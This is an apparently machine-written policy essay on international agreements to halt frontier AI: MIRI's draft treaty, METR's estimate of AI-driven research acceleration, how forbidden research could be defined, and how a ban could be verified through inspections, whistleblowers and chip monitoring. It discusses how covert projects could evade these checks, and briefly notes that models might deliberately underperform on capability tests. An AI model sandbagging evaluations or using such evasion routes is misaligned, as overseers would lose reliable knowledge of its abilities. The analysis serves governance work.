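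Barnett and Scher later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which shares its aim and many of its mechanisms with their earlier proposal. Under the earlier proposal, governments first acquire the means to stop and decide later whether to use them, while under the treaty they commit to stopping and acquire the means as they go.

### How "now" has moved

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, AI that could do useful AI research was hypothetical. In 2026, AI systems were doing part of this work at the leading companies. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, and OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern". These are the companies' claims about their own products. OpenAI also reports strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

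METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a later and more independent estimate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The result varies a good deal with the method.

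| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level on the 1.9 estimate, and to about 1.3 times on the 1.4 estimate. Those gains are substantial but far smaller than what Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, where they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)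 reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not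 yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One year of faster progress, which outsiders can only partly check, is too little evidence to predict when full recursive self-improvement would happen.

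The improvement in AI models since 2022 weakens the case for waiting to halt AI progress. If existing models can speed up frontier research, they may also help draft treaties, make forecasts and carry out some inspections, and states could keep using them during a halt. Supporters of waiting now have to name an ability that a treaty needs and today's models lack.

But the change also makes an immediate halt harder to enforce, because models that already help skilled researchers would stay in use, and a covert project could use them for its own research. If a halt had begun in 2022, violators would have had only models that could do little research for them.

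The METR findings also weaken the case for waiting for a clear signal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the METR report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

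METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of those models. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take about seven months. METR also had access that most outsiders lack. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. An early-warning threshold should come well before disaster, so finding out late that it has been crossed is not itself a disaster. But states that planned to use an Off Switch at such a threshold would need inspectors inside the companies and would have to reach a verdict much faster.

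### Which risk states would take

The strongest argument that the two approaches differ is that they accept different risks. Waiting for better verification tools lets developers build more capable systems first, and one of those systems may cause the catastrophe that an agreement is meant to prevent. A halt now is meant to avoid that risk, but it has to rely on weaker verification, which a covert project may escape.

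A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let a be the chance that states reach and keep an agreement if they try now, and b the chance if they wait for better tools. Let h be the chance that a catastrophe happens during the wait. Waiting is better only if

(1 − h) × b > a

Suppose a is 20% and better tools would raise the chance of success to 30%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk during the wait is below about 33%. If the tools would raise the chance only to 22%, the risk has to be below about 9%. Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows where people disagree. Supporters of waiting expect AI to make agreements much easier to reach and keep. Supporters of a halt expect the wait to be dangerous and doubt that b is much larger than a. In fact, b could be smaller than a. Barnett and Scher point out that AI will probably be extremely useful, both economically and militarily,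 before progress has to stop. States that wait longer may therefore have to give up more.

The formula also assumes that states get only one attempt. If they try now and fail, they can try again with better tools. Let c be the chance that a second attempt succeeds. The chance of success for states that start now is then

a + (1 − a) × (1 − h) × c

If a is 20%, b is 30% and h is 10%, waiting has a 27% chance of success. Starting now has a better chance unless a failed attempt would reduce the later chance of success, c, from 30% to below about 10%.

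If one side cheated on a weakly verified treaty, the other might refuse to sign a better one. Careful developers might also stop under such a treaty while a careless one carried on in secret. Carlsmith warns that if states can sustain restraint for only a limited time, an early halt could use that time up too soon. These are serious objections to a badly designed halt. They apply much less to starting negotiations and building the means of inspection now, which a later agreement would need anyway.

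Some people who favour different final agreements recommend similar first steps. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt alone, which would show other countries that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate. If the lead is too small, they think the United States and China would have to stop together. Lifland also wants an early pause, and would use it to negotiate either a treaty like MIRI's or the best-known plan for a controlled takeoff, which his colleagues designed.

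Once in force, the two agreements would differ in how states responded to a developer's request to train a stronger model. In a controlled takeoff, states could approve the model if they were confident that people could control it, and then use it for safety research. Under MIRI's draft, they would normally refuse until researchers had shown that AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

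## Whether forbidden research can be defined

A government that agrees to forbid dangerous AI research has to tell its researchers which work is illegal. This is difficult because the same discovery can have both dangerous and valuable uses. Suppose a university group invents a "modular" way of training language models, which keeps different skills in separate parts of the network. Training costs half as much, because each piece of text changes only a few parts. The method also helps safety researchers, who can find the part that handles dangerous chemistry and remove it. Whether this work is legal depends on how the rule defines forbidden research.

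### Five ways to draw the line

States could define forbidden research **by subject**, banning a whole field such as research on training general-purpose AI. Universities and funders could apply this rule easily because they already sort work by field. But the modular method belongs to two fields, so its inventors could avoid a ban on training research by presenting their paper as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. AI itself is also hard to define. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition in their draft treaty may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes software such as spellcheckers. They also worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to seek superintelligence by other methods.

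A treaty could define forbidden research by its purpose, so that safety researchers could use the modular method but a company that wanted a cheaper path to superintelligence could not. Both would run the same code, so inspectors would have to judge their intentions. Scher and colleagues discuss a treaty that bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Its wording does not stop a state from making such a weapon by accident. The same gap would be serious for AI, because a developer could build an uncontrollable system without meaning to.

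States could define forbidden research by its expected effect, banning work that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This definition comes closest to targeting the danger itself, but researchers often cannot know the effect until they run the experiment. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Small tests can also understate a gain, since some methods help more at larger scales.

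Officials would also have to decide how large an effect is too large. If training costs normally fall threefold a year, a method that halves them is worth about seven and a half months of progress. A lenient regulator might allow that. But twenty smaller improvements that each cut the cost by 15% would together cut it about 26-fold if their gains multiply, which is about three years of progress.

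**By scale of experiment.** Inspectors could count chips or operations without considering what the experiment is about. However, a study by Barnett that Scher cites found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight could perform 10^21 operations in about a day and a half. The university group could therefore develop its method legally, though it would need a larger run to test it at frontier scale.

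If a limit on scale blocked every innovation that needed more chips than this, and all innovations contributed equally, algorithmic progress would run at half its former pace. A training run at the draft treaty's cap would then take about 11 years to match today's frontier, instead of 5.7.

**An agreement could list what is allowed.** The draft treaty requires training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved techniques. The modular method is new, so nobody could use it in such a run until officials added it to the list, and they could refuse it without predicting its effects. But new safety methods would also have to wait for approval, and officials would have to decide how different a technique must be to count as new. Developers change small details constantly, so requiring approval for every change would delay permitted training too.

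### The draft treaty's definition

Scher and colleagues combine several of these approaches. Their draft restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", and it names four kinds:

- Improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed.
- Distributed or decentralised training that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the limits on computation.
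- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general cognitive abilities.

It is unclear whether the first list item covers the modular method, because the draft does not say whether halving the cost is "dramatic". It also gives no numbers for "materially" or "significantly", even though Scher and colleagues defend their caps on training by arguing that numerical limits prevent disputes over qualitative wording. The four items mention methods for training models but not methods for running them. The commentary says the ban should also cover inference algorithms, so the treaty's text needs to include them.

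A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and the division would review it. States could not conduct, fund, teach, publish or otherwise support prohibited research. In a post about countries outside the treaty, MIRI says these restrictions would still apply to people abroad, so researchers who moved to a non-member country to do prohibited work would still risk arrest.

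The controlled category is the draft's best provision for research with two uses. The university group could keep studying its method under supervision. Sharing the results would be harder, because other safety researchers could not use the method without also learning how to train models more cheaply.

Decentralised training does not by itself make a model more capable, and is on the list mainly because it would defeat verification. The draft treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the machines work together. A method that needed much less bandwidth would avoid the first test, so inspectors would have to prove that the machines were working together. But engineers in ordinary data centres divide training among thousands of chips and try to reduce the traffic between them, and a technique they developed for a monitored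 site might later work across hidden ones.

### Data, chips and interpretability

Better training data can make a model more capable without any new algorithm. Scher expects such improvements to be hard to define in an agreement. A company that corrects errors in its physics texts, for example, is doing something between routine maintenance and research. He suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers use, which models may generate it, or what subjects the data covers. Inspectors could apply these rules more easily than a ban on "better" data, but a company could still improve its data by paying experts to write thousands of difficult problems with worked solutions.

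Chips are easier because engineers can measure their performance. The draft uses a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 scores 15,824. States could forbid new chip designs whose score, or score per watt, exceeds a limit, and check compliance by taking finished chips apart.

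It is hard to decide which chips the limit covers because, as Scher and colleagues concede, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They want to stop chips from becoming more efficient because a secret data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. But the hardwired pause depends on new inference-only chips, and the draft's wording could forbid designing them. States that wanted both measures would need to exempt these chips.

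Interpretability research can also lead to more efficient AI. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed H3, an alternative architecture meant to handle long texts with less computation, by drawing on a finding about how transformers repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Banning all interpretability research would be self-defeating if the halt is meant to last until experts understand how to make AI safe. Safety testing has a similar problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

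### Models that can do AI research

A ban on research by humans would achieve little if anyone could give the same work to an AI system. As an example of a safeguard, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data, which should make the model worse at programming experiments. The finished model would also have to score below a set level on benchmarks of AI research.

Inspectors could check the 5% limit if they had a reliable way to prove what data a developer had used, but such methods need more research. The rule also limits only code's share of the training data, so a developer could include more code by adding more of other kinds of data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens could include 500 billion tokens of code. Officials would also have to decide whether mathematical proofs or textbook chapters on algorithms count as code. The limit would probably make new models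 less useful to ordinary programmers too.

A deeper problem with the benchmark limit is that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. Success on a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools, more time, or extra training. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model might deliberately do badly on them. The 2025 Singapore Consensus notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

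More testing helps only a little. If a model fails a research task 300 times in a row, in independent attempts under the same conditions, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, a covert project that makes 10,000 attempts can expect about 50 successes. The 1% limit also does not apply once somebody gives the model better tools or further training.

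Because officials cannot rule out dangerous abilities, Scher thinks a list of approved models makes more sense than a list of forbidden ones. Before approving a model, officials could require its developer to filter the training data, train the model to refuse forbidden work, or use "unlearning" to suppress particular skills. Scher says none of these methods is robust yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports some progress in reducing hazardous capabilities, but says the methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

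Models that can already help with AI research require rules on how people use them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes uncontrolled automated AI research among the uses that states may need to prevent. Such rules face the original problem of defining forbidden research, because a user could ask an approved model for a safer way to train AI and receive the modular method, which also makes training cheaper.

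### Earlier bans on knowledge and methods

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose: states may not develop or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers organisms that nobody had made in 1975, but it also permits defensive research, which can closely resemble work on weapons. The Soviet Union secretly violated the convention, and the wording has also caused disputes where a state claimed to comply. In 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the project defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention.

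The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, and its three schedules list chemicals that are subject to declaration and inspection. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules in 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England. The general ban still applied because it depends on a chemical's intended use, and member states agreed in 2019 to add Novichok agents to the schedules. A list of forbidden AI methods would probably fall behind in the same way, so an agreement would also need a general rule to cover new methods.

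Life scientists have experience with rules that combine lists with expected effects. Under an American policy from 2012, research needed extra review if it involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls the framework for dual-use biological research the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for capabilities that could enable mass harm, and finds that AI thresholds remain largely qualitative. An AI rule similar to the 2012 policy could require review of any work that changed a listed part of training and cut its cost by more than a stated amount.

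American law restricts information about nuclear weapons based on its subject. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out, unless officials release it. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

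Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount an earlier, voluntary effort in which physicists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water and could never obtain enough of it. The physicists withheld the finding because they understood what it could lead to. A rule limited to weapon designs would have missed it, since it was about how a common material absorbs neutrons.

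The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But they defined the software by what it does, such as evading detection, and security researchers use the same techniques to find flaws. When the United States proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, researchers complained that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of legal uncertainty. The United States abandoned its proposal, and in 2017 the members exempted reports of security flaws and responses to cyberattacks. AI safety researchers could face the same problem if a treaty defined forbidden methods only by their function.

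Biologists have proposed banning one outcome, the creation of "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, which might evade immune systems and natural predators, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards such organisms. The group wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because it could produce useful medicines. Scientists still disagree about how early to stop, for instance whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. The proposal has not had a real test, because the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. A ban on ASI would also target a clear outcome, but the steps towards ASI are much harder to separate from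 ordinary commercial research.

### Who decides, and what mistakes cost

Under the draft treaty, borderline cases would go to the Research Controls division, which would have a representative from each member state. It would answer researchers' questions and could propose new boundaries, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. The article on research sets no deadline for an answer and gives researchers no right of appeal. Representatives might favour their own countries, for example by trying to classify a rival's promising method as prohibited.

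American courts could strike down a domestic ban. Mark and Scher expect them to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A discovery that suddenly made superintelligence cheap to build might meet this test, but a method that cut training costs by 15% almost certainly would not. Restrictions on the small improvements that gradually make a cap on computation ineffective would therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

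Rules on trained models may be easier to defend than rules on ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers algorithms but not model weights. When Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a licence to publish an encryption algorithm, a district court agreed that the requirement restricted his speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could regulate AI in this way, and that normal rulemaking might be too slow.

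If the rule is too broad, states lose useful research and discourage legal work near the boundary. Supporters of a halt want some of this deterrent effect. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. But safety researchers use many of the same methods and would also fear prosecution. If this slowed their work, the halt could last longer, because its end depends on their progress.

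If the rule is too narrow, developers keep finding small improvements that add up, and states cannot make people forget a method once it is public. This is a reason to start with a short list of prohibited work and a broad category of research that requires approval. Officials would then need to approve harmless projects quickly, or the approval requirement would amount to a ban.

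## How a research ban could be verified by known means

Once states agree to forbid some AI research, each will want to know whether the others have stopped. Inspectors cannot observe thinking directly, so they have to look for what research needs and leaves behind, mainly chips, people and records. Scher examines how far this could work but does not settle which research states should forbid.

He considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert project with tight security and secret data centres, and the main difficulty for inspectors would be discovering that it exists. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is much better at building AI, but it generally obeys the law, and inspectors know where to find it and can negotiate access. Lone academics and small groups may act out of conviction, but they lack resources and would progress slowly unless they found a new approach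 to AI.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Group | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements of compliance; review of research plans; review of papers before publication; education for researchers; records; tests for unexplained gains in AI capability; controlled workplaces |
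| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods; review of training data; review of what people ask models to do; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| Limiting the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping current algorithms and data secret |

He ranked the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and left out the least promising ones. A few of those he included, among them everything in the last group, make violations less likely but do not reveal them.

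### What a forbidden project needs

The fewer chips a project needs, the easier it is to hide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much computation past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models behind them. For each one, he added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

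This is the basis for his finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the improvements. The original experiments on the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do the same work in just over a day.

A quarter of the 36 took almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a brief test was enough to confirm this. Some of these still required many chips. ZeRO, a method for training large models across many processors, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

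These figures may understate what a violator would need, because Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and work inside closed companies such as OpenAI. But the figures could instead be too high, since the researchers he studied had plenty of chips and little reason to conserve them, while violators would try to use as few as possible.

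Among improvements that took a significant amount of computation, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs kept growing at their past rate until 2028, the median improvement would take about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a cluster that size than one of eight chips. However, the growth was probably due in part to researchers having more chips, so it might stop under a ban.

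A small experiment can also produce a good idea without showing how valuable it is. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had improved efficiency less than twofold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several small sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer had made training 352 times more efficient.

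The transformer therefore helped at every scale tested, but small experiments would have greatly understated its value. The figure of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Other ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, so a covert team with eight chips could find promising methods but would struggle to tell which matter at the frontier. Finding out would require larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

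Skilled people are scarce as well. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, and an inspection agency could keep track of the leading people in a group that size.

### Evidence from people

Employees often know about a violation before outsiders do. Scher would give them secure ways to report it, including anonymous ones, and strong incentives to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

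An anonymous hotline may not protect someone whose government controls their computer and watches their home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. All the relevant staff would go, each for the same length of time, so that the visits would not reveal who was a whistleblower. Inspectors would show employees what their employer had declared about their work. An engineer who has never heard of a violation might still notice that the declared size of a training run is wrong. To discourage false accusations, inspectors would pay rewards only after independently confirming a report.

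The chance that somebody reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Whistleblowers are a much better safeguard against a large project than a small one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that inspectors would hear about it would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%, and if those 20 were so loyal that each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, 2%. A state that picks its staff carefully and tells each of them as little as possible can reduce both the number of people who know about a violation and the chance that each would report it.

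Interviews can reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors would ask researchers what they have worked on since the ban began and compare their answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. But few people will admit to secret work in front of an official from the government that ordered it, so private interviews seem more likely to get honest answers.

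Lie detectors would add little at present. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, and favors funding research into better methods. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results.

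Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and look for payments for chips or staff, all without the other side's cooperation. To find projects nobody suspects, they would start with the people and organisations most able to run them. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and prohibited interference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, also searches published research for signs of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A treaty body without its own spies would probably depend on its members in the same way.

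Intelligence can also be wrong. Scher cites a 2004 British review for the methods that agencies used to detect secret weapons programmes. The review's subjects included Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, governments had wrongly concluded that Iraq held banned weapons. A small AI project leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme, so analysts would have less evidence to correct a mistake, and an accusation would need support from an inspection.

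### Inspections, auditors and records

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". Inspectors can then visit any facility in the accused state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher uses this as a model for international searches of buildings, files and computers under an AI treaty. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. This would make it harder for local officials to protect a violator, or for foreign officials to search without specific grounds for suspicion.

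No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred violations, or states may have thought an open accusation too damaging. The convention therefore offers a legal model but no evidence of how well such inspections work. For AI, a search would probably be most useful at a suspected data centre, since chips, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to remove quickly. A small research group has less to move, but its members might leave drafts, messages or code behind, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results.

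Permanent auditors have been used for longer. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant to watch daily operations. Auditors at an AI company could attend meetings, question staff and follow projects. Scher also suggests that companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computer use, and hand them over on request. Companies would find this easier to accept than resident auditors, but it would give weaker evidence because they could leave out whatever they wanted to hide. Inspectors could compare a company's records with its products, or require it to log its code so that any later change to the log would be detectable.

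At least five employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that they know of no forbidden research. American law similarly makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Such statements cost little and could catch violations in a company that mostly obeys the law, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

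Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that human inspectors would be enough to verify limits on AI development. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Under their "Whole-Lab Inspection" plan, American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already collect this information, so the companies would mainly have to give inspectors access to it.

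Inspectors would begin with the jobs that use the most computation and check whether they advance AI capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop a company from training a model in coding while allowing training in medicine or safety. Enforcing such detailed rules is more likely to work with auditors who can question the engineers than with sensors. But because inspectors would start with the largest jobs, they may never get to an experiment on eight chips, so a research ban would also require close reading of the code.

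The plan's main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak secrets, because staff talk when they change employers and foreign spies can bribe employees or break into networks. They may be right that much would get out anyway. But a research ban is also meant to stop efficient training methods from spreading, and inspectors who read a rival's code would take those methods home. Their comparison with nuclear arms control has the same weakness. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than twenty years, but counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to build them.

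Baker and colleagues look for ways to check compliance without exposing models, data or code. If states insist on keeping these secret, known methods are not enough, even for checking companies that cooperate. If states are willing to share them, auditors could start work as soon as governments let them in. Rival states have not yet tried inspecting each other's labs in full.

### Showing what monitored chips have done

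A company's logs may not match what its chips did. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the owner run the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the owner have other large clusters it has not declared?

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen segments on computers they trust and comparing the results. If 2% of the segments were false, checking 150 would catch at least one about 95% of the time. However, a cheat might construct records that pass the comparison even though the declared work never took place. Researchers still have to develop tests that would reliably expose this.

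Once inspectors know which code and data an owner used, they can check them against the treaty's rules. AI systems could do much of this review if both sides trust those systems.

For the third question, inspectors could measure electricity. In simplified form, the number of operations that a group of chips performs is

N = P × t × e

where P is their average power in watts, t is the time in seconds and e is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. If N is much larger than the declared work requires, the chips have probably done something else. The difficulty is e, which varies with the task, the temperature and the age of the chip.

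Even a small error in measuring a site's computation could hide a lot of work. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for their computation to within 5%. That 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in a month, five times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. An experiment on eight chips would be less than 0.01% of the site's activity, far too little for the sensors to detect.

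Power sensors can therefore help rule out a frontier training run at a declared site, but not a small research project. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. They think two other methods might also work at smaller scales: network devices that sample the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that sign a record of everything the chips run.

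None of these methods was ready in mid-2025.

| Method | What it would show | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, model and data each chip used | Features secure enough to withstand a state that controls the chips |
| Network devices | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Reliable analysis and, for the strongest version, redesigned hardware around the chips |
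| Power and other sensors, with repeated calculations | Whether the declared work explains all of the chips' activity | Tests for false records, accurate estimates of normal power use and tamper-proof enclosures |

Verification might require replacing the chips already in use with ones that have strong enough security features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead add sensors and network devices to existing chips, but precise measurement might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they still expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them.

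Honest companies could also fail these checks. If a company runs its chips inefficiently, they use more power than its declared work seems to need, which looks like hidden computation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that the company temporarily shut down the cluster.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

The fourth question, about undeclared clusters, is the hardest. Choussat and Khoja think states can answer it because the supply chain for chips is narrow. Governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with owners' declarations, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips.

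Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher at Deakin University, is much less hopeful. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he says he thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules of an AI agreement but a poor one for enforcing them. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, such as halls of centrifuges, whereas the data, algorithms, chips and skilled people behind AI are spread across the world economy. He also argues that companies find ways around restrictions on technology. Within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone.

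The SMIC example shows that export controls can fail, but it is poor evidence about inspection, because SMIC's factories are not hidden. Amir's broader objection is weak for frontier training, which now takes something like 100,000 chips running for months, but strong for the early stages of research. Scher agrees that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and that research needs relatively few of them. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

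He concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Violators could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that propose ideas and write experiment code. Until AI can do most AI research, a covert project needs both skilled people and chips, and either may expose it. After that, it needs only chips. Whistleblowers and interviews, which are among the easiest methods to introduce, would then reveal less, although people would still have to build the data centre, maintain it and give the orders.

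By a rough calculation, a medium-sized secret centre with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, around a fortieth of the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the centre could train a model as capable as Astra after a little over three years of progress and a year of training. If the ban reduced research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the same progress would take more than thirty years.

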